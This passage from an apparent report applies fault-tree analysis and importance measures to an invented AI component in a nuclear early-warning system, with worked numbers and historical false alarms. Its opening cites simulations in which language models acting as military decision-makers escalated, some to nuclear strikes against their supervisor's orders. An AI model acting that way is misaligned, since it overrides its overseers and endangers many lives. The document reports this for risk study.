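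In decision support, AI summarizes the situation for leaders and suggests responses. It could overstate the certainty of an attack, understate the time left or omit the option of waiting. The evidence on language models in this role comes from simulations. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, which Fujimoto and Benz describe, five language models acted as military or foreign-policy decision-makers. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Xu and colleagues found similar behavior in 12 newer models in 2025. Better reasoning did not prevent the escalation, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

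These models are now old, and they made decisions in an invented world rather than advising a person. The experiments therefore give no usable failure rate for a current system, but they are a reason to include bad advice as a basic event.

A cybersecurity component could fail to detect corrupted data on its way to a display. It could also misclassify normal traffic as an intrusion and disconnect a working sensor. In a crisis, officers might interpret the loss of that sensor as a sign of incoming missiles.

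Some AI tasks have no obvious path to a mistaken launch. Lin's examples are predictive maintenance, in which AI identifies parts that are about to fail, and planning cruise-missile routes. Other AI systems could raise the risk from outside the nuclear system. Lin imagines one with authority to attack satellites during a conventional war. If the satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might take their loss as a strategic threat. An analyst who examined only the enemy's equipment would find no AI failure, because the AI belongs to the other side and may be working as designed.

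### The example tree

The small tree below has one AI component, which classifies sensor tracks in the warning system of a fictional country. The country is not in a crisis and requires a second sensor to support any track before officers treat it as a serious alarm. All values are invented for illustration.

| Basic event | What happens | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| I | A natural source gives a false indication | 100 a year |
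| G | The AI creates a false track by itself | 0.1 a year |
| E | Exercise or faulty data reach the display directly | 0.02 a year |
| A | The AI accepts a false indication | 0.01 |
| S | The second-sensor check fails to stop a false track | 0.01 |
| H | Officers fail to reject the alarm | 0.1 |
| L | The leader orders a launch | 0.1 |

I, G and E are initiating events, so they have yearly frequencies. The other four are barrier failures and have probabilities. The AI component appears twice, because it can fail as a filter (A) or start a false alarm of its own (G).

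- **Top event: mistaken launch** (AND gate)
  - A false alarm reaches the officers (OR gate)
    - A false track passes the second-sensor check (AND gate)
      - A false track leaves the AI (OR gate)
        - The AI passes on a natural false indication (AND gate)
          - I: natural false indication
          - A: the AI accepts it
        - G: the AI creates a false track
      - S: the second-sensor check fails
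    - E: exercise or faulty data reach the display
  - H: officers fail to reject the alarm
  - L: the leader orders a launch

The example treats the barriers as independent and gives each the same value for every kind of alarm. Real barriers can weaken together, for instance if officers trust a track more because an AI component produced it.

### Deriving the minimal cut sets

A cut set is any group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if the remaining events would no longer cause the top event when any one of them doesn't happen. Analysts find the minimal cut sets by starting at the top and replacing each gate with the events directly below it.

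The analyst writes the result as a list of sets. Expanding an AND gate makes a set longer, and expanding an OR gate splits a set into several. The analyst keeps expanding gates until only basic events remain.

| Gate replaced | Sets after the replacement |
|---|---|
| Mistaken launch (AND) | {alarm reaches officers, H, L} |
| Alarm reaches officers (OR) | {track passes check, H, L}, {E, H, L} |
| Track passes check (AND) | {track leaves AI, S, H, L}, {E, H, L} |
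| Track leaves AI (OR) | {AI passes on indication, S, H, L}, {G, S, H, L}, {E, H, L} |
| AI passes on indication (AND) | {I, A, S, H, L}, {G, S, H, L}, {E, H, L} |

The same result comes from writing the tree as a formula, with multiplication for AND and addition for OR, and then multiplying out the brackets:

H × L × (E + S × (G + I × A)) = I × A × S × H × L + G × S × H × L + E × H × L

Next, the analyst simplifies the list by writing each event only once per set. For example, a draft might contain {E, H, H, L} because H, the same judgment by the same officers, appears at two places in the tree. Multiplying by H's probability of 0.1 twice would understate the risk by a factor of ten.

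The analyst also deletes any set that contains a smaller one. None of the three sets above does. If exercise data could also enter upstream, where the second-sensor check applies, event E would appear in two branches, and the expansion would produce both {E, H, L} and {E, S, H, L}. The larger set is redundant because E, H and L cause a launch whether or not the second-sensor check fails. Keeping it would count some launches twice in the total.

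The rate of each minimal cut set is the frequency of its initiating event times the probabilities of the barrier failures:

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Mistaken launches a year |
|---|---|---|
| {I, A, S, H, L} | 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| {G, S, H, L} | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| {E, H, L} | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| **Total** | | **0.00031** |

The total corresponds to one mistaken launch in about 3,200 years. The AI component stops 99 of the 100 natural false indications each year and lets one through. It also creates 0.1 false tracks a year, so 1.1 false tracks a year reach the second-sensor check, which lets through 0.011 a year. Exercise and faulty data add 0.02 a year, so 0.031 alarms a year, or one in 32 years, reach the officers. One in ten of those gets past the officers, and the leader responds to one in ten of the alarms that get past them with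 a launch.

The same procedure works on the 2013 tree by Barrett and colleagues. Without nuclear terrorism, each country has three minimal cut sets: one for a mid-level alarm in a calm period, one for a mid-level alarm in a crisis, and one for a low-level alarm that outlasts the decision time in a crisis.

An analyst could fit the example tree inside this larger one by replacing the single calm-period event "a mid-level alarm occurs" with {I, A, S}, {G, S} and {E}, and letting H stand for promotion and L for the decision to launch. The analyst would need a source other than NORAD's yearly totals for the values of the separate causes.

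### What the order of a cut set means

The order of a cut set is the number of basic events in it. In the example tree, {I, A, S, H, L} has order five, {G, S, H, L} has order four and {E, H, L} has order three. Analysts often look at the smallest sets first because fewer events have to occur together. E is by far the rarest initiating event in the tree, but {E, H, L} contributes the most risk because exercise data on the display bypass both the AI component and the second-sensor check.

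However, a cut set's order is only a rough guide to how often it occurs. {I, A, S, H, L} needs one more event than {G, S, H, L} but occurs ten times as often, because natural false indications are a thousand times as common as tracks the AI creates.

A cut set of order one would mean that a single event could cause a mistaken launch. The example tree would have one if the AI component could fire missiles without a further check. {G} alone would then cause a launch every ten years, and {I, A} would cause one every year. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision, so a realistic tree should contain no cut set of order one. AI in other jobs can still reduce the protection. If officers approved whatever the AI component displayed, H would always happen, so it would still be listed in the cut sets but would no longer lower the risk.

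L is not a single-event cut set either. A leader who ordered a nuclear attack without a false alarm would be starting a deliberate war, which belongs under a different top event.

### Four false alarms as partly completed cut sets

Cut sets can also describe incidents that did not end in a launch. An analyst marks the events that occurred and looks for the barrier that held. None of the following incidents involved machine learning, so A stands for the ordinary software or operators that did the AI component's job.

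| Incident | Closest cut set | Events that occurred | Barrier that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise data at NORAD, 1979 | {E, H, L} | E | Officers rejected the alarm |
| Faulty chip at NORAD, 1980 | {E, H, L} | E | Officers rejected the alarm |
| Soviet satellite warning, 1983 | {I, A, S, H, L} | I, A | The duty officer rejected the alarm, and radars did not confirm it |
| Norwegian research rocket, 1995 | {I, A, S, H, L} | I, A, S, H | Leaders did not launch |

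In November 1979 a training tape ended up in one of NORAD's operational computers. A realistic tape contains the data that both satellites and radars would send during an attack, so requiring the two to agree within that data offers no protection. Officers had to compare it with the direct feeds from the sensor sites, which had detected no launch. In the example tree, this comparison is part of H.

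Lin thinks an AI system that integrated all early-warning data to determine whether an attack was under way would almost certainly have treated the tape as a real attack. That conclusion depends on where the system gets its data. If it received only the contaminated data, it could not have detected the mistake, but if it also had the direct feeds, it could have compared the two, as the officers did. Agahi's suggestion of using AI to find faulty sensors would help only if the system had both sources, and a perfectly realistic tape might not look faulty.

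The random missile counts that a failed chip produced in June 1980 are again event E. The counts made no sense, which helped officers reject the alarm. Data from a realistic exercise tape would not have helped them in this way, so H should probably have a different value for each kind of faulty data. H is also too coarse to describe a partial response, such as the bomber crews starting their engines before officers had rejected the alarm.

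In September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported incoming American land-based missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false, and ground radars did not confirm an attack. Barrett and colleagues consider the incident roughly equivalent to a mid-level alarm that officers did not escalate.

Which cut set fits the incident depends on its cause. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from clouds looked like burning rocket motors, which makes the incident a natural false indication (I) that the software accepted (A). Su and colleagues call it a malfunction in a partly automated system. If the equipment had generated the warning without outside stimulus, {G, S, H, L} would fit better. Engineers would respond to the first cause by improving the classification of natural light and to the second by looking for a defect.

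The example tree also assumes a calm period, which 1983 was not. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, and Barrett and colleagues list that time among the periods of heightened alert in Soviet forces. They suggest that in a crisis, satellites may not have had their usual role in confirming an attack, so the second-sensor check may have been weaker than a calm-period value for S would imply.

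The 1995 alarm escalated furthest. The Russian warning system initially identified a research rocket launched from Norway as a possible submarine-launched Trident missile. Barrett and colleagues treat the incident as roughly equivalent to a high-level alarm. The label I fits imperfectly because the rocket was real and only its purpose was misunderstood. S counts as failed because the second-sensor check did not stop the alarm from reaching the leaders. Russian procedures allowed a missile-attack signal based on radar data alone, although the radars had to meet somewhat stricter criteria and track the object somewhat longer.

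The number of missing events is a poor basis for ranking the incidents, because a missing event can be almost certain or almost impossible, depending on the circumstances. The 1995 incident lacked only L, those of 1979 and 1980 lacked H and L, and the 1983 incident lacked S, H and L. But Russian leaders in 1995 had little reason to expect an American attack, so L may have been very unlikely even though it was the only event missing. In 1983 more events were missing, but tension was high.

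The incidents also show that the invented values are far from any real record. In the example tree, exercise or faulty data reach the display once in 50 years, whereas at NORAD this happened twice within seven months. The tree has 0.031 serious alarms a year, compared with six Threat Assessment Conferences in the seven years from 1977 to 1983.

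## The Birnbaum, Fussell-Vesely and risk-achievement-worth measures

The example tree gives a total of 0.00031 mistaken launches a year but does not show how much each event matters. That depends on the decision being made, because the barrier most worth improving may not be the one whose loss for a day would raise the risk most. Analysts therefore use several importance measures. *Development of a Burden Importance Measure for Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Kim and Lee, 2026) names four conventional ones for nuclear plants: Birnbaum importance, Fussell-Vesely importance, risk achievement worth (RAW) and risk reduction worth.

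### The risk as a straight line

Take one barrier and let p be the probability that it fails. If the barriers are independent, the yearly rate of mistaken launches, F, is a straight line in p:

F = ap + b

The term ap covers the cut sets that contain the barrier's failure, and b covers all the others. Event A, in which the AI component accepts a natural false indication, appears in only one cut set, {I, A, S, H, L}. The other four events in that set multiply to 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, which is a. The two cut sets without A add up to b = 0.00001 + 0.0002 = 0.00021 a year. The line for A is therefore

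F = 0.01p + 0.00021

At the present value of p = 0.01, F is 0.00031. If the AI component never accepted a false indication, p would be 0 and the rate would fall to b, or 0.00021. If it accepted all of them, p would be 1 and the rate would rise to a + b = 0.01021, about one mistaken launch in 98 years. All four measures compare some of these three rates. *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, by Laitonen and Niemelä of Finland's nuclear safety regulator, uses the same notation for reactors.

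### Birnbaum importance

Zygmund William Birnbaum, a Hungarian-American professor, proposed his measure in 1969. It is the risk with a component certainly failed minus the risk with it certainly working:

Birnbaum = (a + b) − b = a

This is the slope of the line, so if the AI component's failure probability rises by 0.001, the yearly rate rises by 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

Rausand's *Component Importance* also interprets Birnbaum importance as the probability that a component is critical, meaning that everything else is in a state where the outcome depends on that component alone. The example tree measures launches per year, so its Birnbaum values are also per year. A's value of 0.01 means that about once a century, a natural false indication arrives when the second-sensor check, the officers and the leader would all let it through, and only the AI component can prevent a launch.

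A component's Birnbaum importance does not depend on the component's own failure probability. An analyst could therefore calculate it for an AI component before anyone had measured how often that component fails, provided the failure probabilities in the rest of the tree were known.

Birnbaum importance can rank a more reliable component above a less reliable one. In the doorbell example, the mains supply has a Birnbaum importance of 0.05, the probability that the backup battery is flat, and the battery has one of 0.01, the probability that the mains is out. The mains ranks higher because its backup is weaker. Rausand shows that the more reliable of any two independent components that back each other up ranks higher.

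Birnbaum also proposed a measure for systems whose failure probabilities are unknown, which Borgonovo (2022), in *Reliability Importance Measures*, calls structural importance. It treats every combination of the other events as equally likely and counts the share in which the component is critical. In the example tree, the six other events can combine in 64 ways. A is critical in 1 of them, S in 5, and H and L in 21 each. With the invented numbers, however, A and S have higher Birnbaum values than H and L. The count is a poor substitute for data because it ignores the hundred natural false indications a year that make a filter valuable.

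### Fussell-Vesely importance and risk reduction worth

Borgonovo and Smith (2025), in *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations*, trace the Fussell-Vesely measure (FV) to a 1975 paper by J. B. Fussell. It is the share of the total risk that comes from cut sets containing the component's failure:

FV = ap / F

FV is a ratio of two yearly rates, so it has no unit. For A it is 0.0001 / 0.00031 = 0.32. The risk would fall by 32 percent if the AI component never accepted a false indication, and rise by the same amount if it accepted twice as many.

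Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, introduced the other two measures in a report for the NRC. Risk reduction worth (RRW) is the present risk divided by the risk with the component perfect:

RRW = F / b = 1 / (1 − FV)

A's RRW is 0.00031 / 0.00021 = 1.48. The second form of the formula shows that RRW always ranks components in the same order as FV. Vesely and colleagues intended RRW for choosing the improvements that could reduce risk the most.

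### Risk achievement worth

RAW is the risk with the component certainly failed, divided by the present risk:

RAW = (a + b) / F

Risk achievement worth is named for a component's part in achieving the present, lower level of risk. For A, it is 0.01021 / 0.00031 = 33. If the other barriers work as usual, a day on which the AI component accepts every false indication is as dangerous as 33 ordinary days.

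Vesely and colleagues recommend RAW for deciding which features need the most reliability assurance and maintenance. In *Importance Measures*, Naseri considers RAW suitable for temporary changes, such as taking a component out of service, but says it can mislead for permanent changes, which often leave the component partly available.

Some authors define RAW as a difference rather than a ratio, and others subtract 1 from the ratio. As a difference, A's RAW would be 0.01021 − 0.00031 = 0.0099 a year.

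RAW follows from FV and p. Since a + b equals F + a(1 − p), dividing by F gives 1 + a(1 − p)/F. The definition of FV means that a/F is FV/p, so

RAW = 1 + FV × (1 − p) / p

For A, this gives 1 + 0.3226 × 99 = 33, as before. Laitonen and Niemelä point out that any two of FV, RAW and p determine the third, and conclude that RAW adds no information for an analyst who already has FV and p. They prefer to plot p against Birnbaum importance, since p describes the component and Birnbaum importance describes how well the rest of the system functions without it.

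### Results for the example tree

Large fault trees need software for these calculations. *Fault trees for decision making in systems analysis* describes one such program, IMPORTANCE, which ranks both basic events and cut sets. The example tree is small enough to work out by hand.

| Event | Birnbaum (per year) | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the AI accepts a false indication | 0.01 | 0.32 | 33 |
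| S: the second-sensor check fails | 0.011 | 0.35 | 36 |
| H: officers fail to reject the alarm | 0.0031 | 1.0 | 10 |
| L: the leader orders a launch | 0.0031 | 1.0 | 10 |
| I: natural false indication | – | 0.32 | – |
| G: the AI creates a false track | – | 0.03 | – |
| E: exercise or faulty data reach the display | – | 0.65 | – |

H and L have an FV of 1.0 because they belong to every cut set. If the officers caught every false alarm, or the leader never responded to one, the tree would contain no path to a launch, so both events have an infinite RRW. But their RAW is only 10, much lower than that of A or S. The officers already miss one false alarm in ten, so missing every one could raise the risk at most tenfold.

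FV is useful for comparing proportional improvements. Halving H from 0.1 to 0.05 would halve the total risk, whereas halving A from 0.01 to 0.005 would reduce it by only 16 percent. Birnbaum importance is useful for comparing improvements of a fixed size. Reducing A by 0.005 prevents 0.00005 launches a year, and reducing H by the same amount prevents about 0.000016. The relevant comparison depends on which improvements the country can make. If halving the officers' error rate through better training would cost the same as halving the AI component's, the training is the better investment.

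RAW helps identify what the country should protect. The second-sensor check (S) and the AI filter (A) have the highest RAW values, so losing either would increase risk the most. Engineers should test both often and should not switch either off without a replacement. Naseri recommends using Birnbaum importance with RAW for testing and maintenance, and with FV for design.

*Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) applies the two worth measures to human actions as well as design features, so calculating them for H and L is legitimate. The results need more careful interpretation than those for a pump, because maintenance can't prevent the failures they describe. A RAW of 10 for L means that the risk would be ten times the baseline if the leader launched on every alarm that got past the officers.

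The probabilities H and L multiply every cut set, so they cancel out of the FV and RAW of A and S. If L were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the total risk and A's Birnbaum importance would both be a hundred times lower, but A would still have an FV of 0.32 and a RAW of 33. This cancellation is useful because the probability that leaders launch is the least certain number in the published models. It holds only if the officers and the leader treat every kind of alarm alike, as the example tree assumes.

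An analyst who accepts this assumption could choose "a false alarm reaches the officers" as the top event. H and L would drop out of the tree, but the FV and RAW of A and S would stay the same. The analyst could then compare the total with real records, such as NORAD's conference counts.

Kim and Lee raise the related objection that the standard measures ignore near misses. Two reactor accidents that stop short of core damage have the same outcome in the model, even if the water level in one came much closer to the limit. Kim and Lee therefore assign each simulated accident a burden that grows exponentially as the water approaches and passes the damage level. They multiply this burden by the accident's probability, add up the results, and calculate RAW from the totals with and without the component failed.

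A launch tree has the same limitation, because it records no launch whether the leader rejects an alarm or the AI component filters it out. But water level can be measured, while there is no comparable measure of how close an alarm came to causing a war.

### Why a reliable component can have a low FV and a high RAW

The next table shows the measures for A at different values of the probability that the AI component accepts a false indication. Everything else in the example tree stays the same.

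| Probability of A | Mistaken launches a year | Birnbaum (per year) | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00121 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 8 |
| 0.01 (example tree) | 0.00031 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 33 |
| 0.001 | 0.00022 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 46 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000211 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 48 |

As the AI component becomes more reliable, its FV falls toward zero because it contributes less to the present risk. Its RAW rises because RAW divides the risk with the component completely failed by the present risk, which has become smaller. The risk with the component failed stays at 0.01021 mistaken launches a year, however rarely the component had failed before. At a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the component accounts for half a percent of the present risk, but its complete failure would multiply that risk by 48.

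The risk from such a component is low only because it works so well, so an analyst who looked only at FV might wrongly conclude that it no longer needs attention. Its performance could worsen if an update introduced a fault or if the sensors began to produce data unlike those in its training set.

Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta (2018), in *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications*, show that RAW cannot exceed 1/p. A component that fails one time in ten cannot have a RAW above 10, because its failures are already part of the present risk. H and L are at this limit. Only a component that rarely fails can have a very high RAW, and Vrbanić and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign that the system may rely too much on one barrier.

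They compare two ways of reducing the risk from such a component, and the example tree can illustrate both. Engineers could improve the AI component until it accepted half as many false indications. The total risk would drop from 0.00031 to 0.00026 a year, and A's RAW would rise from 33 to 39. Or they could leave the AI component alone and add an independent check that catches half of the natural indications it wrongly accepts. The total risk would also drop to 0.00026, but A's RAW would fall to 20. Even a check that fails half of the time therefore makes the country less dependent on the AI component.

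A component's FV and RAW can change even if the component does not. Laitonen and Niemelä give the example of a water line with one pump, one valve and a pipe that fails with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Adding a second pump and valve in parallel cuts the system's failure probability from about 0.01 to 0.00002. The pipe's FV rises from 0.001 to 0.47 and its RAW from 99 to about 47,000. Its Birnbaum importance stays at 1, because a broken pipe still disables the system.

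For the same reason, relative measures depend on how much of the risk the analyst has modeled. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, warned that leaving out fires, shutdown periods or human performance distorts the results. The example tree leaves out crises. Suppose an analyst added a crisis branch that did not involve the AI component and contributed another 0.00031 launches a year. A's FV would fall from 0.32 to 0.16 and its RAW from 33 to 17, although the danger from the AI component would be the same and its Birnbaum importance would still be 0.01 a year.

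### Initiating events

The results table gives only FV for I, G and E, because RAW has no clear meaning for an event measured as a frequency. To calculate RAW, the analyst sets a failure probability to 1, so the barrier always fails. Setting G to 1 would instead mean that the AI component creates one false track per year, which is neither a certain failure nor an extreme rate.

The result would also depend on the unit of time. Setting G to one false track a year would make the total risk 1.29 times its present value, while setting it to one a day would make it 119 times as high. Natural false indications (event I) already occur 100 times a year, so setting I to 1 a year would reduce the risk to 0.68 of its present value, wrongly implying that the country is safer when they are certain to occur. Vrbanić and colleagues therefore treat RAW as undefined, in principle, for initiating events.

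FV and RRW do not have this problem because they set the frequency to zero, which is the same in any unit. If exercise or faulty data never reached the display, the total would fall by 65 percent.

For an initiating event, the slope of the risk line is the probability that one such event leads to a launch: 0.01 for E, 0.0001 for G and 0.000001 for I. One case of exercise data on the display is therefore as dangerous as 100 tracks that the AI component creates, or 10,000 natural false indications. These slopes are probabilities, whereas A's Birnbaum importance is a yearly rate, and Laitonen and Niemelä warn against comparing the two.

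The analyst can study a worse version of G by choosing a specific increase and applying a general formula that Naseri presents, in which the relative change in risk equals FV times the relative change in the input. If the AI component created ten times as many false tracks, or one a year, the risk would rise by 0.032 × 9, or 29 percent.

### The AI component as a whole

A and G are failures of the same AI component, so improving or replacing it could affect both. Their cut sets together contribute 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00011 launches a year, so their joint FV is 0.00011 / 0.00031 = 0.35. Eliminating both failures would leave only {E, H, L}, at 0.0002 launches a year, so their joint RRW is 0.00031 / 0.0002 = 1.55. Even a perfect AI component would reduce the risk by only about a third, because exercise and faulty data bypass it.

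The joint FV of A and G is the sum of their separate values because no cut set contains both. The joint FV of A and S is 0.35, the same as S's own value, because every cut set that contains A also contains S. Adding their separate values would incorrectly give 0.68.

RAW is harder to define for the whole AI component because the analyst has to decide what "certainly failed" means for G. If A is certain and G stays at its present rate, the joint RAW is 33. If the component accepts every natural indication and also creates a false track every day, the joint RAW is about 150. An analyst who reports a RAW for an AI component should therefore describe the failure they assumed.

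Groups can also be far more important than their members. If the AI component (A) accepted every natural indication and the second-sensor check (S) failed every time, the country would have about one mistaken launch a year, 3,200 times the present risk. Separately, A and S have RAW values of only 33 and 36. Without the second-sensor check, A's Birnbaum importance would rise from 0.01 to 1 a year. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that a group of reactor components can be significant even if none of its members is.

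Splitting one failure into several basic events can cause another error. Suppose an analyst replaces A with A₁, in which the AI component misreads sunlight on clouds, and A₂, in which it misreads another source of heat. Setting both events to 1 and adding their cut sets would imply that the component accepts 200 false indications a year when only 100 occur. For RAW, Naseri proposes replacing both events with a single one, simplifying the cut sets, and only then setting that event to 1.

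A similar rule applies if H has a different value for each kind of alarm. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, describe how their software treats such conditional probabilities as versions of one event. The program calculates the event's RAW by setting all versions to 1 together, and its FV by adding up the values of the versions.

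### Why FV values are not shares of the blame

The seven FV values in the example tree add up to 3.68 because each cut set counts in full toward the FV of every event it contains. {E, H, L} contributes 65 percent of the risk, and the full 65 percent counts toward each of E, H and L. The sum is the average number of events in a cut set, weighted by each set's contribution to the risk.

A perfect AI component would therefore reduce the risk by 35 percent. The remaining 65 percent should not be attributed to people and other equipment, since perfect officers would reduce the risk by 100 percent.

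The initiating events are an exception because every cut set contains exactly one of them, so their FV values of 0.32, 0.03 and 0.65 add up to 1. Thus 65 percent of the risk begins with exercise or faulty data, and 3 percent begins with a track that the AI component creates. These shares describe only how launches begin and do not include the AI component's failures as a filter.

Under several other measures, the inputs' scores do add up to 1, but the scores differ from one measure to another. One is the differential importance measure, which Borgonovo and George Apostolakis proposed in 2001. It scores each input by its share of the change in risk when every input changes slightly. If all seven inputs in the example tree rose by 1 percent, the AI component's two failures would account for 10 percent of the increase.

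Another approach divides each cut set's rate equally among its events, which would give the AI component 7 percent of the risk. Game theorists divide a joint gain among players in a similar way. *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip, 1981) explores the connection between this kind of division and reliability measures. Both results depend on how finely the analyst breaks down the events in the tree. If the officers' judgment appeared as two successive checks with the same combined effect, the AI component's share would drop to 8 percent under the first method and 6 percent under the second.

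The Barlow-Proschan measure uses the order of events instead. It is the probability that a component's failure is the one that brings the system down. Borgonovo and Smith calculate it for two parallel water lines, each with a pump and a valve. Each pump has an FV of 0.61 and each valve 0.41, so the four values total about 2. The Barlow-Proschan values are 0.3 for each pump and 0.2 for each valve, which total 1. In the example tree, this measure would attribute every mistaken launch to L, because the leader's order always comes last.

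### Three definitions of Fussell-Vesely

Rausand remarks that the literature does not always define importance measures consistently, and FV is the clearest case. Authors use the name for at least three quantities:

- **The cut-set share.** The probability that at least one cut set containing the component's failure occurs, divided by the probability of the top event.
- **The fractional contribution.** The fraction of the risk that would disappear if the component were perfect. Rausand calls this criticality importance.
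- **The conditional probability of failure.** The probability that the component has failed, given that the top event has happened. Borgonovo and Smith define FV this way.

In the example tree, the first two definitions agree because launches from different initiating events add up. They differ when cut sets overlap and the probabilities are high. Bäckström and colleagues explain this with a system that fails if any two of its three components fail. If each component fails with probability 0.01, each has a cut-set share of 0.668 and a fractional contribution of 0.664, so the choice of definition hardly matters. If each fails with probability 0.5, the cut-set share is 0.75 and the fractional contribution is 0.5.

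The gap comes from the cases in which all three components have failed. These cases count toward X's cut-set share because the cut sets that contain X have occurred. But repairing X would not help, because the failures of Y and Z are enough to bring the system down. Bäckström and colleagues, who work for the developer of the risk-analysis program RiskSpectrum, recommend the fractional contribution for setting priorities because it has a clear meaning in an exact calculation. Analysts who add up the cut-set probabilities will not notice the difference. With failure probabilities of 0.5, this shortcut gives 0.67 under both definitions, which is wrong for both.

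The conditional probability equals p × RAW. For A it is 0.33, close to the FV of 0.32. The small difference comes from launches that begin with exercise data, in which the AI component may be prone to accept a false indication with no effect on the outcome. The difference can be large for a component that often fails. An irrelevant machine that is broken half the time would score 0.5 on this definition and 0 on the other two.

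Different formulas for Fussell-Vesely (FV) importance are most likely to give different values for a launch tree when one barrier can fail in several ways, each of them likely, as might happen in a crisis. An analyst who compares published FV values should first check which formula produced them.

### Rankings when the inputs are uncertain

All the values so far are calculated as if the inputs were exact. If A's probability is uncertain, so are its FV and RAW, and the importance ranking of events can change. Borgonovo traces research on this problem to Howard Lambert's 1975 work.

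Suppose the probability of A is equally likely to be 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. At 0.01, the value in the example tree, E has a higher FV than A, 0.65 against 0.32. E also ranks first at 0.001, with 0.91 against 0.05. But at 0.1, A ranks first, with 0.83 against 0.17 for E.

Averaging over the three cases does not settle whether E or A ranks first, because the two ways of averaging give opposite orders. If the analyst calculates FV in each case and then averages the results, E gets 0.57 and A gets 0.40. The analyst can instead average the yearly rates first and then divide. The mean of A is 0.037, so its cut set contributes an average of 0.00037 launches a year out of a total of 0.00058. This gives A an FV of 0.64 and E an FV of 0.34.

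The second method suits a decision about expected launches because it gives the most weight to the case with the highest risk. Eliminating A would prevent 0.00037 launches a year on average, compared with 0.0002 for E. The first method weights each case equally, even though the total risk is more than five times as high when A is 0.1 as when it is 0.001.

The rankings by RAW and Birnbaum importance also change. When A has a probability of 0.001, its RAW is 46 and S's is 10. At 0.1, A's RAW is 8 and S's is 84, because many more false tracks reach the second-sensor check. A's Birnbaum importance stays at 0.01 a year, while S's ranges from 0.002 to 0.1.

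An analyst can often avoid averages by finding the value at which a ranking changes. The cut set {I, A, S, H, L} contributes more than {E, H, L} if A is above 0.02. Engineers deciding whether to address the AI filter or the separation of exercise data first would therefore mainly need to know whether the AI component accepts more than 2 in 100 natural false indications.

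## Why importance differs from the risk that AI adds or removes

In the example tree, the cut sets that contain an AI failure account for 35 percent of the risk. Removing the AI component would lower the risk by that much only if its replacement never made an error, because Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) compares the present risk with the risk under a perfect component.

### The same tree with a human screener

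Suppose the country removes the AI component and has a person examine every natural false indication. The person accepts 5 percent of them, compared with the AI component's 1 percent, but never creates a track from nothing. The probability of event A therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.05, and G falls to zero. These values, like the rest of the tree, are invented.

The cut set {I, A, S, H, L} now contributes 100 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005 mistaken launches a year. {E, H, L} still contributes 0.0002, so the total is 0.0007, compared with 0.00031 with the AI component. Replacing the screener with the AI removed 56 percent of the risk, even though AI failures contribute to 35 percent of the remaining risk.

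| What does the AI component's job | Mistaken launches a year | Where the comparison matters |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect component | 0.0002 | FV |
| The AI component | 0.00031 | Present risk |
| The human screener | 0.0007 | Effect of introducing the AI |
| A component that accepts every false indication | 0.01021 | Risk achievement worth (RAW) |

FV helps engineers decide whether to improve the AI component, and RAW helps them decide how carefully to guard against its failure. A government deciding whether to install the component needs to compare it with the screener, and neither measure provides that comparison.

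The AI could have had the same importance and raised the risk instead of lowering it. If the screener had accepted only 0.5 percent of false indications, the total with the screener would have been 0.00025 a year, and the AI would have raised the risk by 24 percent. Its FV would still be 0.35. The AI would have left the risk unchanged if the screener had accepted 1.1 percent.

### Faster answers and shorter windows

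So far the AI component has changed the risk only through its performance as a filter. It can also change the probabilities of other events while working as designed.

Decision time is an example. In the formula from Barrett and colleagues, the share of low-level alarms still unresolved when time runs out is e^(−w/y), where w is the decision time and y is the average resolution time. Suppose the decision time is 10 minutes, and AI cuts the average resolution time from 3.5 minutes to 2. The last column of the table assumes eight low-level alarms in a three-week crisis, about the average in the old NORAD counts.

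| Situation | Window | Average resolution time | Share unresolved | Unresolved alarms per crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 5.7% | 0.5 |
| AI speeds up the officers | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.7% | 0.05 |
| Leaders then shorten the window | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 8.2% | 0.7 |

The share depends only on the ratio of the two times. The AI cut the resolution time by 43 percent, so the benefit disappears once leaders shorten the window by the same proportion, to 5.7 minutes. No row of the table involves an AI failure, so a list of AI failures would include neither the improvement nor its reversal.

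Leaders might shorten the window simply because faster answers let them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 roundtable where a panelist argued that slowness can calm a crisis because it leaves room for diplomacy. The report contrasts this with the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy, which treats AI adoption as a race.

A shorter average may also hide the alarms that matter most. Suppose AI explained 43 percent of alarms instantly but left the others as slow as before. The average would still drop to 2 minutes, but 3.3 percent of alarms would outlast a 10-minute window instead of 0.7 percent. This pattern is plausible because the alarms that are easiest for AI to explain are probably those that officers already settle quickly.

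### Crises and the readiness to launch

AI outside the warning system could change how often crises occur. In the 2013 model, crises contribute about half of the mean risk of 0.02 mistaken launches a year, so doubling their frequency would raise the mean to about 0.03.

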